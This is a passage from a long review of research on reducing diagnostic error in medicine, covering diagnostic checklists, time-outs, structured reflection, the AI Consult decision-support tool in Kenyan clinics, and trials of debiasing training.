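The researchers designed half of the tracings to provoke a bias. Some came with a note suggesting a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and others showed two problems, so that the reader might stop after finding one. Trainees averaged 0.67 errors on the ordinary tracings, 1.08 on those with a misleading note and 1.82 on those with two problems. The last figure is higher partly because a tracing with two problems gives the reader more to miss, so the misleading notes are better evidence that bias can cause errors. The bias checklist didn't reduce errors on either type, although the trainees had just studied these biases and had the questions on the screen. Few doctors on a ward would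 be so well prepared. Norman and Monteiro also worked on this study, but the content checklist, which they would be expected to favour, didn't reduce errors either.

It isn't clear why the feature list worked in 2015 and not in 2019. The 2019 tracings may have been too easy for the senior trainees, who made only 0.60 errors per tracing. That doesn't explain why the list failed to help the first-year doctors, who made 1.52. Perhaps they checked the listed features but didn't recognise what they saw, though novices had gained the most from the same list in 2014. The 2015 study was also small, so its result may have been partly luck.

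Sibbald and colleagues cite only one earlier head-to-head comparison, by Shimizu, Matsumoto and Tokuda in 2013, which favoured content checklists. Medical students made fewer errors on written cases when they used a list of possible diagnoses, but not when they used a bias checklist. The differences were small and inconsistent, with the benefit appearing only in easy cases in one group and only in difficult cases in another.

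### A mnemonic that doctors liked

A bias checklist should be most likely to work on cases written mainly to trigger biases. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O’Sullivan and Schofield (2019) wrote ten such cases and used them in an online trial of SLOW, the mnemonic described earlier. Participants ranged from medical students to senior doctors. After each case, half of them had to work through the four SLOW questions on screen before continuing.

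The SLOW group diagnosed an average of 2.8 out of ten cases correctly, and the control group 3.1 (95% confidence interval for the difference, from 0.94 fewer to 0.45 more). O'Sullivan and Schofield had hoped for a 10% improvement and wanted 168 participants. They recruited 300 but analysed only 76, because about three-quarters gave up or left unusable answers. Taken at face value, the interval rules out a gain of half a case in ten. The heavy dropout makes it less trustworthy, because those who finished may have been unusually patient people, who may need SLOW least.

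Some of the cases could hardly have shown a benefit. Only one participant in the trial correctly answered a case that depended on considering how common a disease is. It is also doubtful that people used the mnemonic as intended. The SLOW group had four extra questions to consider after every case, yet took 1,472 seconds over the ten cases compared with the control group's 1,359, a difference that could be due to chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield suspect that some participants simply clicked through. The surgical checklist has the same problem with fidelity, although in this trial the software made everyone "complete" the procedure.

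The favourable opinions came from 20 other people, students and doctors in Edinburgh, who talked through the cases aloud. The first five worked without SLOW and the other 15 used it. Users thought it made them more thoughtful and more accurate. They still rarely changed an answer, but the researchers noticed that after considering the opposite, many added precautions to their plans in case they were wrong. The online trial measured only correct answers, so it would not have detected this. Such precautions can matter, because a wrong diagnosis is less dangerous if the doctor sends the patient home with clear instructions about when to come back. But the interviewers knew who was using the mnemonic, and five people is a small comparison group.

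### Pooled results and false alarms

*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman, Gunput and colleagues, 2022) combined 29 experiments, with 2,732 participants in total, on tools meant to help individual doctors or students reason while diagnosing. Results varied widely, partly because three experiments had trained people with the tool beforehand. Without those three, the average gain in accuracy was 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move someone from the middle of the unaided group to about its 58th percentile.

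Staal and colleagues consider this pooled effect small but clinically important. They found no factor associated with larger gains, so a hospital can't use the pooled figure to choose between types of tool. Zwaan and Staal (2020) looked at the two kinds of checklist separately in an earlier review commissioned by AHRQ, *Evidence on Use of Clinical Reasoning Checklists for Diagnostic Error Reduction*. They describe the effects of content checklists as often small or limited to a subgroup of clinicians.

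Most experiments use cases in which something is wrong with the patient, so an average gain in accuracy can hide the harm done when a checklist makes a doctor see disease in a healthy person. In general practice at least a third of heart tracings are normal, and misreading them as signs of disease would send healthy people for tests. Staal and another group of colleagues therefore gave 42 first-year trainees in general practice nine tracings, of which three were normal, three showed a common rhythm disorder and three showed signs of poor blood supply to the heart. The trainees read them without help, and a week later read the same nine again with either a bias checklist or a content checklist.

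Accuracy on the normal tracings did not fall. It was 64% at the first reading, and at the second it was 73% with the content checklist and 68% with the bias checklist. Across all nine tracings, the improvement fell just short of statistical significance. Nobody read the tracings twice without a checklist, so practice may explain the higher scores and may also have hidden some false alarms. With about 40 trainees reading three normal tracings each, the study was also too small to detect a slight increase in false alarms. The trainees were already cautious before they had a checklist. More than 90% of their management errors for patients with a normal tracing or the rhythm disorder were unnecessary referrals to a cardiologist, and the checklists did not change this.

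Unlike the Berlin students, these trainees did not become more confident. Their confidence also matched their accuracy more closely at the second reading, especially with the bias checklist. A procedure that helped doctors recognize which of their diagnoses to doubt would be valuable even if it corrected none of them, because the doctors could then ask for help. But the average gap between a trainee's confidence and accuracy did not shrink significantly, and practice could again explain the closer match.

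### Content or bias

The results fit the knowledge account better than the bias account, at least for students. The Berlin list helped only when it included the right diagnosis. Neither the Berlin prompt, nor the bias checklist for heart tracings, nor SLOW raised accuracy significantly.

Defenders of the bias account can reply that these checklists were too brief to be a fair test. The misleading notes on the heart tracings did cause errors, so bias is real even if this remedy for it doesn't work. The knowledge account doesn't easily explain why the feature list helped cardiology trainees who already knew every item on it.

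For someone choosing a checklist, the results matter more than this dispute. Checklists of possible diagnoses for the patient's symptom have the best evidence, though most of it comes from people still in training. There is little evidence so far that questions about bias lead people to change correct diagnoses, but there is also little reason to spend a doctor's time on them.

### What written cases leave out

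Whoever writes up a case has already decided which findings matter enough to include. Harrison Alter misdiagnosed aspirin poisoning partly because he never asked how many tablets his patient had taken. A written version of that case would have to either state the number, which would give away the answer, or omit it, leaving readers no way to ask. The Berlin simulation was closer to practice because students chose their own tests. But the tests cost nothing, and students ordered 22 to 24 of the 30 with or without a checklist, so the experiment could hardly show whether a checklist leads doctors to order too many.

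Researchers also choose cases that people get wrong, since otherwise there would be nothing to correct. Without help, the Berlin students were wrong half the time, and O'Sullivan and Schofield's participants were wrong about 70% of the time. A checklist does more good where errors are common, so these experiments test it under favourable conditions. A checklist that corrected the same share of errors would prevent only a fifth as many at an error rate of 10% as at 50%.

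A participant in an experiment also uses the list because it is on the screen, and it is always the list for the right symptom. On a ward, a doctor has to remember the list, find time for it and decide which of the patient's complaints to look up. Even in Iowa, with a researcher standing outside the door, physicians asked to go through the list away from the patient in 14 of 53 cases, usually because they feared that hearing the possible causes would upset the patient. None of the patients who did hear the list seemed upset, and reading it aloud led to only one extra test.

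## Experiments with time-outs and second looks at a diagnosis

Unlike a list of diseases, which gives a doctor something new to read, a time-out may offer only another chance to think. Researchers have tested several ways of using that chance. Doctors can work slowly and carefully from the start, or they can give a diagnosis, then take a second look at the case and change their answer if they wish. They can also use structured reflection, in which they review a diagnosis by listing the findings for and against it and its alternatives.

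Telling doctors to slow down has not helped. In an experiment described in *Think Twice*, by Mamede, Hautz and colleagues, doctors who diagnosed written cases as fast as they could were as accurate as doctors who worked carefully and reflectively. In another, doctors who summarised the case and listed alternatives before choosing a diagnosis did no better than doctors who went with the first plausible one.

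Studies that only compare diagnosis time with accuracy have conflicting results. In one, trainees' faster diagnoses tended to be more accurate, while the physicians in *Think Twice* were slightly more accurate when they took longer over their first answer. Neither result shows how slowing down affects accuracy, because hard cases take longer and so do doctors who don't recognise the disease.

### A free second look

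An experiment at teaching hospitals in Hamilton, Ontario, tested what doctors do when they take a second look at their diagnoses without being told how. Forty-seven trainee doctors quickly diagnosed 16 written cases, aiming to finish the whole set in 20 minutes. They were then told to go through all the cases again, reconsider the evidence carefully, and decide whether to keep or change each diagnosis. On this second pass, half of them could reread the full case, while the others saw only the main complaint and a photograph of the patient.

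The trainees changed only 60 of their 745 diagnoses, although 436 were partly or completely wrong. The number of fully correct diagnoses rose from 309 to 322. Six of the changed diagnoses had been fully correct, and their scores fell by an average of 0.8 points on a two-point scale. Trainees who could reread the case made more changes but were no more accurate.

The researchers concluded that trainees who knew the disease diagnosed it correctly the first time, and that the others lacked the knowledge to benefit from a second look. That may be true, but the trainees spent an average of 97 seconds on each case the first time and 17 seconds the second time. The experiment is better evidence of how little time doctors spend on an optional second look than of what a thorough one could achieve.

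*Think Twice* tested a more demanding version with 167 physicians in Bern who had just sat the Swiss certification exam in internal medicine. Each physician diagnosed eight difficult written cases and had to revisit each case immediately after giving a first diagnosis. Mamede and her co-authors randomly assigned each physician one of four instructions for the second look. A correct diagnosis scored 1 and a partly correct one 0.5.

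| Instruction for the second look | First score | Final score | Seconds spent on second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a final diagnosis | 0.21 | 0.23 | 79 |
| List findings that support the first diagnosis | 0.24 | 0.31 | 108 |
| List findings against it | 0.22 | 0.26 | 117 |
| List both | 0.19 | 0.25 | 129 |
| All physicians | 0.22 | 0.26 | 108 |

The overall improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but it removed only about 5% of the errors. It may also partly reflect rushed first diagnoses, since participants were told to give the first diagnosis as quickly as possible without losing accuracy. No group spent the same total time on a single reading, so the experiment can't show whether returning to a case is better than reading it once for longer.

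The gains under the four instructions did not differ significantly, and Mamede and colleagues concluded that confronting physicians with the evidence was no better than sending them back to the case. But all three groups that listed findings gained more than the group that didn't, and with about 40 physicians in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The largest gain came from looking for support for the first diagnosis. This is surprising because if second looks work by breaking a doctor's attachment to a first idea, looking for contrary evidence should have helped most.

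Mamede and her co-authors think a second look helps when it leads doctors to notice findings they had missed or misread. This would explain the heart-simulator experiment mentioned earlier, in *Do you have to re-examine to reconsider your diagnosis?* (Sibbald, de Bruin and Cavalcanti, 2013). Checking helped only the doctors who could examine the simulator again. The explanation fits less well with the Hamilton experiment, where rereading the case made no difference to accuracy, though 17 seconds leaves little time to notice anything.

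### Structured reflection

Structured reflection takes more work. The doctor writes down a first diagnosis and lists the findings for and against it, then names other possible diagnoses, does the same for each, ranks them and chooses. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, which tested a way of teaching the method to trainees, adds that doctors should finish analysing one diagnosis before thinking of the next, and should count a missing symptom against any diagnosis that ought to have produced it. After instruction, only 11 of the 17 trainees who explained the method on video described it perfectly.

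The method might have helped Harrison Alter, who knew about aspirin poisoning but diagnosed pneumonia. If he had listed the findings against pneumonia, he might have seen how poorly it fitted and looked for another explanation.

In several experiments by Mamede and her collaborators, doctors' accuracy on complex cases improved by 40% or more after structured reflection. This is a relative gain, so a doctor who was right 30% of the time would be right at least 42% of the time. The method also corrected errors that the researchers had induced by first exposing doctors to a similar-looking disease, which is some of the best evidence that more thought can undo a bias. But it took five to seven minutes a case, which would add about three hours to the day of a doctor who used it for 30 patients. Mamede and her co-authors accept that it is too slow for ordinary practice.

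Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) got a different result in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*. In a 2016 review of methods for improving diagnostic reasoning, Lambe and her colleagues had judged guided reflection the most consistently successful, based on five studies. Mamede and her collaborators had done most of those studies, so an independent test was valuable. In the new experiment, 186 medical students in Dublin diagnosed four written cases. One group gave only a first impression. The other two went through structured reflection, in which one was asked for two alternative diagnoses and the other for six.

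| Group | First diagnosis right | Final diagnosis right | Right diagnosis among all those the student wrote down |
|---|---|---|---|
| First impression only | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Reflection, two alternatives | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| Reflection, six alternatives | 45% | 41% | 72% |

Reflection did not improve the final diagnosis. Asking students for six alternative diagnoses was no better than asking for two, partly because those asked for six gave only three on average. In nearly 30% of cases, students who reflected wrote down the right diagnosis and then chose another. The Berlin students who used lists of diagnoses had the same difficulty, though less often.

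Mamede and her co-authors suggest that some studies found no benefit because they asked doctors to reflect throughout the diagnosis instead of returning to check a first answer. That can't explain the Dublin result, because those students did return to a first answer, following nearly the same steps as Mamede's doctors. Lambe and her co-authors suggest that students already reason slowly, so reflection adds little, and that the cases in their study were difficult but not complex. Students may also know too little about each disease to weigh the findings, even when they can name it. On present evidence, structured reflection probably helps trained doctors with complex written cases, but there is little reason to expect it to help beginners.

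### Doubt as a guide to error

A time-out triggered by doubt would still be useful if doctors doubted mainly their wrong diagnoses. The Hamilton trainees had some sense of where their errors were. They changed 18% of their completely wrong diagnoses, 10% of the partly correct ones and about 2% of the fully correct ones. But they left 130 of the 158 completely wrong diagnoses unchanged, and the new answers they gave for the rest averaged only 0.5 out of 2. These figures don't measure doubt directly, because some trainees may have doubted an answer but kept it because they had nothing better. Still, 18% is close to the one in five assumed in the earlier example of a pause triggered by doubt.

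The Dublin students did worse, changing 30 wrong diagnoses to right ones and 40 right diagnoses to wrong ones. By a rough calculation, they corrected about one in eight of their wrong answers and spoiled about one in five of their right ones. With only 70 changes, chance could explain why more were harmful than helpful, but the students clearly could not reliably tell which answers needed changing.

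In the eye-tracking experiment *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, trainees diagnosed cases that came with a correct or an incorrect suggestion. They were just as confident when their diagnosis was wrong as when it was right. They spent longer on cases with an incorrect suggestion, so some may have noticed that something didn't fit, but this did not lower their confidence. A hospital that lets doctors decide when to pause should therefore expect to miss most of their confident errors.

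### Time-outs on hospital wards

The few studies on real wards mainly show that staff rarely take time-outs. At a large American teaching hospital, researchers offered doctors on admitting shifts optional aids, including a checklist to prompt a diagnostic pause, an app that suggested further diagnoses, breathing exercises, privacy screens and noise-cancelling headphones. Complete records covered 37 doctors and 160 patients. Doctors used the checklist in 17 of 44 shifts and the app in three. One doctor dismissed the checklist as material for third-year medical students.

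Compared with the months before, the doctors were no more or less confident and listed about the same number of possible diagnoses. They ordered more laboratory tests, an average of 6.1 per patient, up from 4.7. The researchers did not measure diagnostic errors, so nobody knows whether the extra tests found anything.

In *Diagnostic Reboot* (Walayat, Chaucer and colleagues, 2021), senior trainees used a diagnostic tool whenever a patient's diagnosis was still uncertain 24 hours after admission. Only seven patients qualified while the tool was in use. The trainees ruled out the leading diagnosis in three of them, compared with 13 of 25 patients in the control period. The study had too few patients to judge the tool's effect.

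Another approach lets someone other than the doctor call a time-out, so one can happen even when the doctor has no doubts. *Leveraging diagnostic timeouts to foster interprofessional communication* (Bowen, Demeritt and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that trained nurses on a 48-bed children's unit in Cincinnati to call time-outs and added prompts to their routine to help them identify suitable patients. Nurses called 13 time-outs in six months. Six of these led to further investigation, and two to a higher level of care.

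In a survey beforehand, 28% of 90 nurses said that at least one of their patients in the previous eight weeks would have benefited from a time-out. Even if several nurses were thinking of the same child, 13 in six months looks low. Further investigation also does not prove that the first diagnosis was wrong, and Bowen and colleagues did not report whether errors fell.

No trial appears to have shown that diagnostic time-outs reduce diagnostic errors in real patients. The evidence for formal discussion between colleagues is somewhat better. In one emergency-department study, it cut adverse events by nearly five percentage points. But a colleague adds knowledge that a time-out does not, and adverse events include many problems other than misdiagnosis.

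### Software that interrupts the clinician

In Nairobi, clinician Vyonne Njeri saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, and thought he had a cold. Her computer displayed a yellow box with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri said she would otherwise have sent him home, according to WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). She had no doubts about her diagnosis, so she would not have taken a time-out that depended on having them.

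The box came from AI Consult, a tool used by Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Whenever a clinician finishes an important field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, and yellow is advice that the clinician may open or ignore. Red produces a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes the decision.

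Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. An earlier version ran only when clinicians clicked a button, which they did in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Clinicians also began to ignore the alerts when there were too many.

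Korom and co-authors compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda had randomly given half the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group each note came from. With the tool, clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits. That works out to errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it.

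Those rates are far above the 20 per 1,000 primary care visits mentioned earlier, partly because the raters counted faults such as a missing secondary diagnosis. The raters saw only the notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make a diagnosis look better supported without making it more accurate. Errors in history-taking fell by 32%, twice as much as errors in diagnosis, which suggests that the tool was best at catching missing information. OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and chose the raters, so an independent test was needed.

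In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients seen with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients in each group answered the calls.

Clinicians also did not always act when the software interrupted them. In the first month, visits in the AI group ended with an unresolved red alert almost as often as visits in the other group, where the software recorded alerts without displaying them. Penda responded by coaching clinicians, enlisting enthusiastic colleagues at each clinic and giving clinicians a score that compared them with their peers. Unresolved alerts then fell substantially, and the tool's effect on errors grew. Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that two patients who died during the study might have survived if clinicians had followed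 the tool's alerts. In one case, the clinician ignored several red alerts.

In a later trial in the same network, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included deaths and unresolved symptoms.

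| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

Slightly more patients in the AI group had a treatment failure, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower in that group. The adjustment is reasonable because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without it, and another contributed 90 with it and 585 without. If failures were more common at clinics where more patients were in the AI group, the raw figures would hide a benefit. But a result that changes direction with adjustment is fragile, and neither the raw nor the adjusted difference was statistically significant. WEMU's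 report of a 23% decrease in treatment failures gives only the adjusted figure.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it (interval 1.28 to 2.36). This supports the earlier finding, but it too depends on notes that the tool helped to shape. Measures closer to clinicians' actions changed less. The groups did not differ significantly in correct antibiotic use for fever, new diagnoses of high blood pressure or diagnoses of malnutrition in young children, though some of these comparisons involved few patients.

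The trial may have understated the benefit. It began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used the tool before and may have learned from it. It also gave clinicians no extra incentives to act on alerts. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that treatment failure was so rare that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. The average estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

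Automatic alerts can reach a clinician who has no doubts, but the trial also shows that errors still get through when the clinician is not persuaded. Reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers thought the clinician's response was justified only 28% of the time.

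AI Consult differs from an ordinary time-out in both content and timing. Njeri's alert interrupted her and specified which organ to examine and why. Neither Kenyan study can separate the value of the interruption from that of the information. A trial could do so by interrupting another group of clinicians at the same moments and only asking them to reconsider. The information probably matters more, since the Hamilton trainees changed so little when asked to reconsider.

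## Trials of training people out of biased judgement

An alert like AI Consult's reaches the clinician during the visit, whereas a debiasing lesson helps only if the clinician remembers it.

The broadest evidence on such lessons comes from students. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, reviewed 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants and 383 effect measurements. They pooled 160 of these measurements, from 41 studies, to estimate how much training reduced the chance of committing a bias. Trained students did better than control groups by an average of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). That would move a student from the middle of the untrained group to about its 60th percentile.

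The interval shows how uncertain the average is. Results also differed between biases. In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, members of the team write that overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, hardly decreased, even in students who understood it. Representativeness was also hard to reduce. This is judging by resemblance to a typical case, as Croskerry did with the forest ranger.

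The true average may be smaller than 0.26. Swaryandini and colleagues judged every trial to have an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning flaws in its conduct that could distort the result. They also found some signs that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished. They left open whether students use the training outside the classroom.

The more successful lessons had students make decisions, see the bias in their own answers and find out at once where they had gone wrong. Games worked better than lectures, and teaching about several biases together worked better than teaching about one. One reason feedback matters, according to a statement from the University of Queensland (2025), is that people tend to remember only the times they were right.

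### A detective game and a training video

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared lessons with and without this kind of practice. A US intelligence research agency funded the work, which targeted biases that affect intelligence analysts. In a computer game called *Missing*, the player searches for a neighbour who has disappeared and must make decisions on limited evidence. After each of three levels, experts explain the biases, and the player gets a score for their own bias and practice problems with immediate answers. In one type of problem, a cake turns out well after the cook replaces the usual ingredients with margarine, honey and brown flour. To test whether the honey made the difference, the player should go back to sugar but keep the other two substitutes.

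The alternative was a video that took half an hour, while the game took about an hour. The video defined the same biases, acted out examples and gave advice, but offered no practice or feedback. In the first experiment, 243 people in Pittsburgh completed the training, which covered the belief that one is less biased than other people, the habit of explaining behaviour by personality instead of circumstances, and confirmation bias. In the second, 238 people completed training on anchoring, representativeness and the assumption that others think as one does. Everyone took a test of bias before the training, straight afterwards and 8 or 12 weeks later. A separate test measured how well they could recognise the biases and tell them apart, and average scores on it before training were between 35 and 39 out of 100.

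| Training | Fall in bias straight after | Fall in bias at follow-up | Knowledge of biases straight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% after 8 weeks | 59 |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% after 8 weeks | 69 |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% after 12 weeks | 63 |
| Second experiment, video | 26% | 19% after 12 weeks | 74 |

People who watched the video learned more about biases than people who played the game, but the game reduced bias more. In the second experiment, the game's advantage at 12 weeks could have been due to chance. Even so, naming a bias seems to be a different skill from avoiding it, which is a problem for lessons that consist mainly of definitions and examples.

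The falls in bias are harder to interpret, because neither experiment had an untrained group. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) describe a later experiment in which some people watched a video unrelated to bias. Eight weeks later they also scored as less biased, though they improved less than people who had played a game. Taking the test again therefore accounts for some of the improvement. It doesn't explain the difference between the game and the video in the first experiment, since both groups took the same tests. Korteling and colleagues also dismiss the results for anchoring, because answers to the questions meant to measure it were not consistent enough with each other.

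Players showed some sign of having learned a general lesson. The first game taught players about three forms of confirmation bias, but the test covered six. Players improved about as much on the three untaught forms as on the taught ones, and after eight weeks they had kept more of the improvement on the untaught forms.

Confirmation bias and representativeness fell a lot here, which is odd because Swaryandini and colleagues found them hard to reduce. Part of the reason may be that Morewedge and colleagues compared people with their own earlier scores, which makes any training look more effective, while the trials in the meta-analysis had control groups. An hour of practice with personal feedback may also work better than most classroom lessons.

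### An unannounced case about a racing team

A test full of trick questions reminds people to be careful. Critics of debiasing training, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, have argued that its effects won't carry over to ordinary decisions, where people get no such reminder.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested this at HEC Paris, a business school. The school offered graduate students a free session with the *Missing* game. The students also had to solve a business case in one of their regular courses, which had different teachers and made no mention of the game. In the case, each student led a motor-racing team and had to choose between racing and withdrawing. The story and the likely winnings favoured racing. One graph plotted past engine failures against temperature and showed no clear pattern. A second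 graph, drawn to a different scale, showed the races without a failure. Only students who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold. The case is a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not (odds ratio 0.55, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.92). That is one better decision for every seven or eight students trained. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally reported that trained students were 29% less likely to race, but its percentages give a reduction of 19%, the figure in the publisher's current abstract.

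Students chose their own training sessions rather than being randomly assigned, and those whose session fell before the case counted as trained. More careful students may have signed up for earlier sessions, which could explain the gap between the groups. The trained group did score higher on a short test of the tendency to reflect, though the game itself might have caused that. Two checks make it less likely that self-selection explains the gap. Adjusting for reflection scores, grades and work experience made little difference, and the gap was wider among the 50 students who played within a day of the case, before or after it. But the researchers did not register their analysis plan in advance, so they were free to choose among several ways of analysing the data.

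It is less clear what the students learned. The game teaches players to look for evidence against their own hypothesis, but when trained students explained their decisions, they gave hardly more arguments against racing than untrained students did (1.23 on average, compared with 1.08). The main difference was that they gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45, compared with 2.07). They were also less confident in their decisions.

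These results could mean that the game just made students more cautious. Sellier and colleagues reject this explanation because students' confidence did not explain the effect of training on their choices. But someone can be confident about a cautious decision, so confidence is a poor measure of caution. The cautious choice was also the correct one. A second case in which the team should have raced would have shown whether trained students judged the evidence better or were just more willing to withdraw.

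Korteling and colleagues suspect that players learn a "trick" for testing a hypothesis but remain as prone as before to noticing and remembering evidence that fits their beliefs. In their review, they found only 12 articles that measured the effect of training at least two weeks later, and only the HEC study tested it in a truly different setting. They dismiss that result too quickly, partly because they misread the 19% as the share of students who had transferred their training. It is a relative reduction, and the absolute difference was 13 percentage points. But they are right that one classroom exercise cannot show how people will decide elsewhere.

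Little is known about how long the effects last either. None of the 12 articles followed people for more than 12 weeks, and Korteling and colleagues think a useful study would need to last at least a year. In one four-week study they describe, teaching people to spot analogies between situations improved a combined score for four statistical biases, but produced no lasting improvement on any bias measured separately.

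At HEC, 57 students had played the game six or seven weeks before the case, and 63.2% chose to race, nine percentage points below the untrained group. With so few students, that difference could easily be due to chance. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between students trained recently and those trained weeks earlier, but this is weak evidence that the effect lasted.

### Lessons for doctors

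Trials in medicine have given mixed results. *Debiasing and Educational Interventions in Medical Diagnosis* (Tung and Melchiorre, 2022), a review posted without peer review, covers 17 studies of lessons and tools meant to reduce bias in diagnosis. Eight reported better diagnostic accuracy and five reported no improvement. The other four measured something else, such as knowledge of biases. Thirteen used written cases to measure accuracy, and none examined decisions about real patients or followed participants over the long term. Only 30 of the 1,530 participants were attending physicians, the senior doctors who make many of the final decisions in hospitals.

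Poor research doesn't seem to explain the successes. Of the seven studies that Tung and Melchiorre rated as good, five were successful, compared with one of the four they rated as poor. The numbers are small, and the ratings were partly subjective. *Debiasing health-related judgments and decision making* (Ludolph and Schulz, 2018) also found that most of the methods it reviewed were at least partly successful.

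The review by Tung and Melchiorre gives inconsistent counts of the studies that improved accuracy. It reports improvement in six of the eight studies that used lessons about biases, which appears to favour such lessons. But when the successes it reports for lessons about strategies and for tools are included, at least ten studies must have improved accuracy, even allowing for studies that combined two approaches. The review gives the total as eight. It also counts one study as teaching about biases that mainly taught doctors about diseases.

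Jonathan Sherbino and his colleagues tested a more direct form of debiasing by teaching medical students cognitive forcing strategies, which are rules for interrupting one's own thinking. For example, a doctor who finds one fracture on an X-ray might always look for a second. Tung and Melchiorre describe the effect in Sherbino's 2011 study as limited, and a later controlled trial by his group found no benefit. These results agree with the earlier experiment on heart tracings, in which learning about biases did not reduce trainees' errors.

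Considering the opposite, or asking why one's first judgement might be wrong, is one of the best-known strategies. Korteling and colleagues cite several experiments in which it reduced biases, though most research of this kind tests people straight after training, on tasks similar to those they trained on. *"Consider-the-Opposite" Debiasing to Improve Self-Assessment Accuracy in Anesthesiology Trainees* (2025) describes an attempt to correct doctors' misplaced confidence in their abilities this way. Trainee anaesthetists rated their technical skills and their communication and leadership, then did the exercise and rated themselves again.

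The trainees' ratings of their own technical skill became no more accurate (a change of 1.0%, 95% confidence interval from 7.5% worse to 10.0% better). Their accuracy on communication and leadership improved by 5.6%, less than the researchers had decided in advance would be worthwhile. The study compared trainees only with their own earlier ratings, and it did not measure diagnosis. Still, the result makes sense, because thinking of reasons for doubt does not tell trainees who have misjudged their skill how well they performed. Feedback does, which may be why overconfidence fell in the student trials.

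### Teaching what separates two diseases

Doctors can also learn to resist a bias without studying biases. In a 2020 trial, Mamede and a different group of colleagues tested training against availability bias, the tendency to think something likely because examples come easily to mind. A doctor who has just seen one disease may diagnose it in a patient who has a similar-looking one. The researchers taught physicians which findings distinguish such diseases, and later tested whether a recently seen case would mislead them. The training made the physicians less susceptible to the bias when they diagnosed written cases. Tung and Melchiorre take this as a sign that teaching doctors about diseases matters more than teaching them how to reason.

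Harrison Alter's case shows how the two approaches differ. A lesson on availability bias would have given him a general warning that he would have had to remember while treating a patient whose diagnosis seemed obvious. Practice in telling early pneumonia from aspirin poisoning might have made him think of poisoning as soon as he found clear lungs and slightly acidic blood. He knew the basic facts about aspirin poisoning, but he may have lacked practice in comparing it with the disease he had been seeing every day.

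This helps to explain why training works in some trials and fails in others. A doctor who has learned the name of a bias still has to notice it in their own thinking, which Zwaan's experiment suggests is hard, whereas one who has learned a distinguishing feature only has to notice it in the patient. The *Missing* game falls between the two. It teaches general methods, but players practise them on specific problems and find out whether they were right.

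Experts in other fields also tend to do well where they have had practice and feedback. Morewedge and colleagues point out that weather forecasters, who soon learn whether it rained, judge the chance of rain accurately but are overconfident about general knowledge. Philosophers trained in logic are as inconsistent as other academics when they judge similar moral dilemmas. Long courses in statistics do seem to improve people's reasoning about everyday problems, but they take far more time than a workshop on bias.

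Practice in separating pneumonia from aspirin poisoning doesn't help a doctor diagnose a blocked artery in the leg. A medical school that taught about diseases would therefore need a lesson for every important pair that doctors confuse. The evidence for preferring this teaching to debiasing training is also indirect, because Sherbino's and Mamede's groups tested different lessons on different people. Mamede's result suggests that a recent case can mislead doctors, as the bias account predicts, and that better knowledge of the diseases protects them, as the knowledge account predicts.

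### Lower bias scores and fewer errors at work

Researchers have shown that training can reduce biased answers on tests, in some cases for two or three months. The evidence that it improves decisions in a new setting comes mainly from the HEC students. Nobody has shown that it reduces doctors' errors with real patients.

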